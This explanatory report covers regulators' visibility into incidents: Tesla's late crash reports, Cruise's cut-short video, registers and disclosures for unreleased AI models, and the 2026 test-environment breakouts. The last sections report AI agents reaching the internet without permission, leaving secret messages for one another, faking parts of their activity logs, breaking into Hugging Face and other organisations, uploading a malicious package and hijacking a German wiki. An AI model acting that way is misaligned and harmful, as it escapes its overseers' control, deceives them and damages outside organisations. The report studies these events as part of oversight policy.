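In its September letter, NHTSA also said it had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with its driver-assistance systems engaged, and that Tesla might not have reported them. It asked Tesla for a list of any such cases. In its October letter, NHTSA dropped that request and asked more generally how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, including ones that the car's data don't support.

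NHTSA also asked Tesla why it hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which the British newspaper The Independent had covered on 8 September 2025. Tesla blamed the crash on a drunk driver. Tesla may have a good answer, since the order doesn't apply if the system was off for the last 30 seconds before the crash. Still, NHTSA was using a newspaper article to check whether a crash was missing from its own database.

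Tesla's reply was due on 21 November 2025. There has been no public sign since then of a finding, a penalty or an end to the audit.

NHTSA could spot the late reports by comparing the date of each crash with the date Tesla reported it. That method can't find crashes that a company never reports. The 120 or so reports on the list are evidence that Tesla's system had failed for months at a time, but they don't show how many crashes are still unreported.

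### Crashes the company does not hear about

A carmaker can comply with the order in good faith and still leave out crashes, because it can't report a crash it doesn't know about. Many modern cars automatically send data to the manufacturer, a practice known as telematics, but this can fail. In its audit letters, NHTSA said it had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in Tesla's cars had affected some of the late reports. It also asked about outages in data transmission from the cars and in the software that searches Tesla's databases. It excluded cases in which the crash itself had damaged the equipment, though such damage also causes data loss and is presumably a more common cause in severe crashes.

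Sensors also detect some reportable events better than others. A car can record that its air bag deployed, but it has no direct way to record that a passenger felt ill an hour later and went to hospital, or that a pedestrian it brushed at low speed was hurt. The manufacturer learns of these events from customers, police, lawyers or the press.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers have 1,000 reportable crashes with one maker's Level 2 system engaged. The car tries to send crash data in 700 of them, and the data arrive 90% of the time, so the company learns of 630. It learns of a fifth of the other 370, or 74, from people's complaints. Even if the company honestly reports all 704 crashes it knows of, NHTSA's database will lack almost 300. Any system will miss some crashes if cars don't always transmit data and people don't always complain.

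The problem is probably smaller for robotaxis than for cars sold with driver assistance. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems tend to have more advanced recording and telemetry, so companies can generally report their crashes in detail. Robotaxi operators also own or manage their cars and will notice if one fails to return, while companies that sell cars with driver assistance have to keep track of vehicles that belong to their customers.

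The order's broad definition of notice is meant to compensate for this. A lawsuit counts as notice even if the company has no matching data from the car, and the company must report alleged crashes without waiting to verify them. But this works only if the company has staff who read complaints and pass them on. A company with poor internal communication will report fewer crashes, so its record will look better.

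NHTSA compares companies' crash reports with police reports, media coverage and consumer complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should. In May 2026 it rejected suggestions to require independent verification, saying this would delay the reports and add to the burden on companies. A systematic comparison could find individual omissions and also let statisticians use the overlap between independent lists of crashes to estimate how many crashes are on none of them.

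One investigation gives a rough idea of how much information comes from sources other than mandatory crash reports. When NHTSA began to examine whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving was committing traffic violations, it had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 Standing General Order reports that might relate to the problem. Tesla's mandatory reports were therefore about 18% of the 80 items. The order doesn't cover a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, so Tesla had not necessarily failed to report the other incidents. NHTSA would have known much less about this problem from crash reports alone.

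### Details that companies leave out

A regulator can know about a crash but not the most important fact about it, as happened after Cruise's crash in October 2023.

That August, the California Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to expand its commercial service to 24 hours a day. Within days, its cars blocked emergency responders, stalled at junctions and were in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal option was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It instead reached a voluntary agreement under which Cruise halved its fleet, according to the California State Assembly.

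On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging. A viewer who saw only the beginning would blame the hit-and-run driver, might even credit the Cruise car for stopping, and would not know to ask why the car had then driven on with a person underneath it.

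Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, and it never regained permission to run driverless cars. General Motors later stopped funding it, and the robotaxi service did not return. Uber lost far less after it tested without a permit in 2016. Companies that consider hiding a detail now have a precedent for how serious the consequences can be.

The Assembly's paper doesn't explain how the DMV learned what the rest of the video showed. The crash was already known, so a duty to report it would have helped the DMV little. The DMV needed the complete recording. Under the 2026 rules, when police issue a notice of a traffic violation, the DMV can request video as well as data on the car's speed, braking and steering. Even if a company cut the video short, speed data for the whole incident would show that a stopped car had started to move again.

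Regulators sometimes have crash details that the public can't see. NHTSA publishes crash reports every month, but it lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds all three on virtually all of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts.

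Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. This doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous, because NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed for a fair comparison. Lambert believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's. A manufacturer that gets more data from its cars also learns of more crashes to report.

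Lambert is trying to identify the fatal crashes behind the redacted reports. The public versions still contain the city, the month, the vehicle, the type of road, the speed before the crash and the time. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a matching fatal crash in the local news. The press had covered these crashes as ordinary accidents, and readers didn't know that Tesla had reported its driver-assistance system as engaged shortly before or during the crash.

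The Standing General Order is probably most valuable for showing whether a computer was steering when a car crashed. Police usually learn of a serious crash without the manufacturer's help, but it is much harder to establish from the roadside what was steering, and the company may be the only one with the data.

### Would a crash expose a hidden programme?

Disengagement reports had almost no chance of exposing an undeclared testing programme, because only permit holders had to file them. Uber had no permit when its cars ran red lights in San Francisco in 2016, so it filed no reports about them with the DMV.

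Crash reports are more likely than disengagement reports to reveal an undisclosed test, because NHTSA's order covers prototypes and doesn't depend on a state permit. Suppose a company on the service list is secretly testing a new system that has a reportable crash every 100,000 miles on average. If the crashes are independent of one another, the probability of at least one in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−*m*/100,000), which is 18% for a programme of 20,000 miles and more than 99% for one of 500,000 miles. A small programme could therefore easily finish without a reportable crash, and a safer system would, on average, be tested for longer before having one.

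The company would still have to file the report. If it had been testing illegally without a permit, it would have a strong reason to hide the crash as well. It might succeed if the car hit a wall at night, but probably not if the car injured someone, because the victim or the police could contact NHTSA.

NHTSA also has to find new companies some other way before it can add them to the service list, and it expects to add about four a year. The order covers only crashes that a company learns about at least ten days after NHTSA serves it. NHTSA would have to ask separately about anything that happened before.

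The order has one advantage over California's testing rules because it also applies to systems that companies call Level 2. Tesla uses that label, so it has no autonomous test miles to declare to the DMV, but it must still report serious crashes to NHTSA. NHTSA found that companies had filed some Level 2 systems as automated driving, and vice versa. But a mislabelled report of a fatal crash still reaches the agency, which can then ask what the system was.

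## Do registers and notices reveal unreleased AI models?

To learn about an unreleased AI model, an authority has to rely mostly on documents from the developer, because it can't discover the model through a crash on a public road, as it might with a self-driving car.

Governments have created many registers and notices since 2023, but most of them identify a developer or describe a model at its launch. An American authority is most likely to learn of a particular model before launch through the confidential risk summaries that California and New York require, or through the early access that developers can choose to give the federal government. The summaries may arrive months after the developer's employees start using the model.

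### Federal rules

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required AI developers to tell the Commerce Department about any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers had to report planned training as well as training already under way, so the government could have known about a model before it existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

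Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), relies on developers to volunteer. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The public launch may come weeks after that release, so officials could see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do.

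The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit. A developer that never asks about its model does not breach the order, and officials may never hear of the model.

A developer can't tell for itself whether its model qualifies, because the threshold is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead. This might improve the decisions, but the centres would still see only the models that developers brought to them. A cyber benchmark could also miss a model whose main danger is in another field, such as biology.

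The agencies had finished the framework for this scheme by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

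The plan discussed at the meeting exempts lower-cost "open" models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. In 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai, two people with knowledge of the meeting confirmed that the government would not test open-weight models for now. The government therefore gets no early look at the releases that are hardest to reverse, since a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

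### State laws

New York has the closest thing to a register. Under the state's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that the statement identifies the developer but not the systems it runs internally. A company that registers in 2027 could build and retire several models before it renews in 2029. California's DMV, by contrast, has a list of individual self-driving cars.

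The New York law applies only to models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no such limit. The narrower scope may help New York in court, because judges can strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. It could also let a developer avoid the register by keeping a model out of New York, although this would be awkward for a company with customers or engineers there.

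California has no register, so the state has to work out which companies its law, SB 53, covers. The law requires two routine documents about models: a transparency report, which a developer must publish on its website before it deploys a new frontier model, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers must send to Cal OES. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so no public report is due while only the company's own staff use it.

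New York now requires both documents too. Its approach originally differed a good deal from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York "neatly into alignment", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. It is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A disclosure requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor inside a company might come across a model that the company had not mentioned to the state, but it is not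 yet known how often this would happen.

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This threshold is convenient because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the number measures the computation used in training, not the model's ability. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, then finds a way to train an equally capable successor with half as many. At 7.5 × 10^25 operations, the successor would not be a frontier model under any of the three laws, so the developer could use it internally without mentioning it in a summary.

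The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the state laws, but they mostly require transparency about companies' procedures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The accounting firm KPMG describes such a framework as protocols for how a developer will manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a company could write a good one without naming any model.

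### Europe and China

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. According to the think tank Third Way, the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case, based on their capabilities. The Commission could therefore include an efficient model like the successor in the example above, if it knew the model existed.

The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models that present systemic risk, including those above the threshold. Each notice concerns a particular model, so it could reveal more than New York's register. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that the company has not put on the market.

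The difficulty is that the Act distinguishes between models and systems. Training produces a model, and a system is that model plus the software and tools that make it useful. The Act's scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, but for systems it also covers a company that puts one into service "for own use".

Kwon and Casper argue that the Act indirectly covers most internal models. A model usually has to be connected to the company's tools and data to do real work, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has integrated it into a system and put that system into service. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper don't think the exemption would cover a company that uses AI to speed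 up work on its next commercial model.

How far this argument extends is untested. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed model report under the EU's code of practice could be due when the company's engineers start relying on the model. If not, the AI Office may have only the developer's general safety framework until launch.

China has a register of generative AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must file with the country's internet regulator if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a company does not have to register a model that only its own engineers use, however capable the model is.

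### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in how European and American rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026. The rules were unclear about which internal models they covered, checked models at fixed points although internal models change continuously, and left regulators dependent on what developers chose to reveal. Since then, New York has amended its law, Illinois has passed one, and the federal government has started its voluntary scheme.

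California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, so their scope is still unclear. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. That use is surely extensive, but it is much harder to classify a trial in which ten engineers use a new model on real work for three weeks. Early notice would be most useful at this stage.

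An unreleased model may come into regular use inside a company without anyone clearly deciding to deploy it. The number of engineers using it might grow from ten to 50, someone might give it permission to launch experiments, and after a few months the company might not be able to work easily without it. A rule that requires an assessment before deployment works poorly in such cases.

Internal models can also change quickly between reports. A company has to keep a public product fairly stable for its customers, but it can retrain an internal model every day or split it into several versions for different teams. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose.

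California and New York let developers describe their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, so the states have limited control over which earlier version a developer uses for comparison. Suppose a company considers an improvement of ten percentage points on a hacking test important enough to report, and its model improves by two points a month. If the company compares each version with the previous month's, it will have nothing to report after a year, although the model has improved by 24 points. It would report after five months if it instead compared each version with the last one it reported.

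The EU's code is better in this respect because it ties updates to events, such as giving a model more tools or computation. But the developer still judges whether the change was material. The new federal scheme doesn't fix the problem either, because officials who examine a model for 30 days learn what that version can do, and the developer can keep training it afterwards.

Regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close. An authority can demand documents about a model only if it knows that the model exists and that the law covers it, but the facts that would establish this are in the documents. Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department could not use these powers against a developer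 it had never heard of. The bill would also ban deployment by developers that don't comply, but it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a purely internal model.

New York's register partly solves this problem by showing the state which developers to ask. The confidential summaries give the state some information about internal risks, but neither New York nor California can check them independently. The laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, so officials can't easily tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

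The rules for some other dangerous activities are stricter. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans for clinical trials before they begin. The Illinois audits and the federal government's direct access to models are steps in this direction, because they let outsiders examine more than a summary. But the federal scheme covers only companies that volunteer, and the audits can't have found anything yet.

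### One model from training to launch

A hypothetical example shows how these duties fit together. In 2028, a large American developer with engineers in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The example assumes that today's laws are still in force, that the company registered in New York in 2027, and that it sends its internal-risk summaries at the end of each quarter.

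| Date in 2028 | What the developer does | What it has to file | What it can volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Finishes training | Nothing about this model in the United States; possibly a notice to the European Commission | A request for the NSA to decide whether the model is covered |
| 24 January | Lets engineers use the model for real work | Nothing immediately in the United States; possibly a European model report | The same request |
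| 31 March | Reaches the end of the quarter | Summaries of internal-use risk to California and New York | More detail than the summaries require |
| 1 April | Prepares to give partners access | Nothing | Access for the federal government, 30 days ahead of the partners |
| 1 May | Gives 20 outside companies access | A transparency report on its website | Tests by outside institutes |
| 12 June | Launches the model worldwide | A European model report, if it has not already filed one | Further tests |

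The company doesn't have to tell the American authorities about the model until 31 March, 67 days after its engineers began using it. New York already knows that the company exists, but the state's register doesn't show the new model. A critical safety incident could force an earlier report, though a model that works as intended would not cause such an incident.

The state might not learn of the model even in March. The summaries cover only the assessments of internal risk that the company has made. If the company decides in January that its engineers are still trying the model out and not yet using it extensively, it may postpone the assessment and leave the model out of the first summary. California also lets a company propose another reasonable schedule. If the state accepted one summary every six months, the first would be due on 30 June, 18 days after the public launch.

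Because the partners are third parties, the transparency report is due on 1 May unless the company is sharing the model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, which SB 53 does not count as deployment. A report on 1 May would tell the public about the model six weeks before the launch. The report can wait until June if the 20 partners are testing the model for flaws, but not if they are using it to protect their own networks. Some partners will probably do both, and then the deadline depends on which purpose is the main one.

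Suppose the company cancels the launch in April because the model is more valuable as an internal researcher. The transparency report and early access for officials are then no longer scheduled. California and New York still receive a summary each quarter, so they may know more about the model than the federal government does. The state laws add the most in this case, because there is no launch date from which anyone else could learn of an entirely internal model.

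A dishonest company could leave the model out of its summaries. It would risk a penalty if someone found out, but the authorities could not tell from the timetable that a summary was incomplete.

### What officials have learned so far

Outsiders can't tell how many models the state summaries have revealed, because the summaries are confidential. Examples from the voluntary federal channel are easier to find, since companies sometimes announce that they have used it.

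The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By 25 June 2026 the company had told the White House about the unreleased model's capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release for some time. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch to a preview for a small group of partners, and it told officials about the partners' participation. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

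The government therefore knew about a frontier model before the public could use it. OpenAI had approached the government about a model it wanted to sell and would soon have announced anyway, so this is not a case of a register revealing something a company had hidden.

How voluntary the arrangement was is also debatable. On 12 June, two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that other developers took this as a warning. Adam Conner, who wrote it, also wrote the October article on the unpublished framework. The think tank is a prominent critic of the administration, but others have reached similar conclusions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that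 a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which companies could try their models early. They now need government approval for their lists of partners, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House says participation is voluntary. If the sources are right, officials must learn of at least some models before the partners receive them.

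This pressure could make developers more willing to tell the government about models they intend to release, but it may make them less willing to disclose models they could keep to themselves. OpenAI told the government about GPT-5.6 and had to postpone its planned open launch. A company that uses a model only internally avoids this risk by saying nothing, and Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for that. Companies may have more reason to withhold information as the government does more with it.

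The older voluntary channel is testing by CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute argues that developers could agree to share models with new capabilities a few weeks before launch without a new law, and that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool. The events of June lend some support to the concern about political use. But CAISI's record of cooperation comes from companies that were about to release a product, so it is weak evidence of whether they would volunteer a model they never meant to sell.

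Transparency reports have helped outsiders challenge a company over a released model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

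The dispute is about how to read OpenAI's framework, and the claim is a watchdog's allegation, not a finding by the state. Still, the watchdog could compare OpenAI's promises with the company's report on the model. It could not have done this for an internal model, because OpenAI would not have published a report on it.

### Will British testers still get early access?

The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested frontier models before their public release, but it may be losing that access. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither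 company had responded to Kelly by publication, so the account rests on Politico's sources.

Both companies had launched new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. The institute can test a public model much as any customer can, but by then it is too late for the developer to delay the launch if the institute finds a dangerous flaw. The institute also may not get to examine versions without the usual restrictions.

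A delay of a few weeks would matter less if the institute could count on seeing each model before launch. But if American tests finish just before launch, the institute may have only a few days with the model beforehand, or none. Executive Order 14409 sets no rule about foreign governments. The unpublished framework might, but Conner lists this among the questions outsiders can't answer.

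## Did incident reporting catch the AI breaches of 2026?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The duty to report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

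### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

OpenAI was testing "agents", AI models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own. Most were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, and the main one was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

The models left their test environment and entered the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

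| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal system | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team notices messages and internet use in late May |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the shared system fails | OpenAI's security staff, who don't yet grasp what the messages mean |
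| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, and agents get back online | Apparently nobody |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's security staff |
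| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | Everyone |

OpenAI had evidence of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume.

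This is a problem for any reporting duty that starts when a company "discovers" an incident, because it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Tesla's late crash reports raised the same question. OpenAI's case is harder because the team that saw the first signs may not have realised they were seeing an incident.

Hugging Face had much less information. It recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and could reconstruct the attack, but it couldn't tell which model was responsible. The first authority to learn of the break-in was probably a law enforcement agency, and Hugging Face would have reported it as an attack by an unknown party.

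In its first public account, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That fits the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and published its own account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI might eventually have traced the attack from its own alert, but it is hard to be confident of that because the signs from May had led nowhere for weeks.

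### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

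The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

The 15-day deadline applies to reports sent to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The 24-hour notice of an imminent risk of death or serious injury can go to any appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. Cal OES might therefore not be the first to hear of an emergency.

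The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this definition well. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. The attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, so the damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining possibility is deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that nobody had designed the test to produce this behaviour, but would also have to show that it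 demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" might help.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

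This defence has some merit, because technology companies deal with minor intrusions all the time, and an office that received a report of each one could easily miss the few that matter. But the spokesperson's description fits an AI company that suffers an attack better than one whose models carry one out. A state could require companies to report attacks by their own models without requiring reports of every minor intrusion, such as a stolen password.

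Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If no event reaches the threshold, a company can comply by filing nothing, and the state can't distinguish it from a company that is illegally failing to report.

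State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but didn't consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which might have given someone a reason to look at OpenAI's test environment, but we can't know whether an auditor would have found the problem in time. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

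A wider duty would probably have made little difference. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, but the company told the public on 21 July. Cal OES would have gained a formal document and perhaps some confidential detail, but not an earlier warning. For that, the law would have had to cover the unauthorised internet use in May, before any outside company had complained. With 15 days to report from late May, OpenAI would have had to file in the first half of June, about a month before the break-in.

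SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so in principle Hugging Face could have reported this one to Cal OES. But anyone filing a report must explain why the incident qualifies, and Hugging Face didn't know whether a frontier model was involved. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

The narrow definition will also affect the official statistics. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the office's reading, the Hugging Face break-in would not be included. California could record no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though four developers' models entered other organisations' systems that year.

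### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

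All three had happened in tests built by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates frontier models for several developers. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic told Irregular and the three victims on 27 July.

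Irregular then told other developers about the same fault. OpenAI received its notice on 29 July, about a model that had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) traced Meta's incident to Irregular as well. Google's incident became public last. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

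| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | By 7 August, from Meta |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
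| Anthropic, a fourth incident | Its own further search, August | 9 September, from Anthropic |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has said the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue. The article dates the incidents to May, but the earliest of Anthropic's first three was in April and its fourth was in January. The fault, or one very like it, had therefore been exposing outsiders to attack for months before anyone noticed.

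The contractor, Irregular, was well placed to see a pattern that no single developer could, but Anthropic says neither company knew of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review found it. It is likely that Hugging Face's post led to OpenAI's disclosure, that the disclosure led to Anthropic's review, and that Irregular then alerted the other developers. Irregular notified OpenAI 13 days after Hugging Face's post.

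These discoveries were not independent, so four disclosures are weak evidence that such breaches usually come to light. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder, Anthropic would have had less reason to search in July, and Irregular might have taken longer to find the fault. KQED wrote in July that the silence of Google, Meta and others did not mean they had no incidents to report, and Google and Meta both turned out to have had one.

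A reporting duty would have helped most in Google's case. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them seven weeks later. A 15-day deadline would have expired in mid-August, about five weeks before the story. SB 53 did not cover these breaches either, because they injured nobody. Google says it contacted the affected organisations, so they did not have to learn of the breaches from the newspaper.

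Victims cannot be relied on to report an incident first. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of its three victims, and neither had noticed the attack. In the same group of incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, whose security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Removing the package did not reveal that an AI developer's test had produced it. Hugging Face similarly caught its intruder without knowing whose it was.

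Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic says its first search overlooked a set of test runs that had internet access, and that it found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigator. Those runs led it to discover the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If it had filed a compulsory report in July, the report would have been honest but would have left out the January incident. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report for this reason.

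In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, began a hacking evaluation on 25 July and deliberately gave the models internet access. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. OpenAI heard from the institute on 3 August and published the next day.

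The institute found this activity because it was running the test. Its monitoring could not have detected what models were doing inside OpenAI.

### The German website

On 4 September, Reuters reported another incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (CP24, 2026). The story relied on new outside research and two people familiar with the matter.

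The website was DseWiki, a wiki about programming. In *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits the agents had made in May and June, which nobody had detected until late August. Outsiders could find the edits because they were on public pages the whole time.

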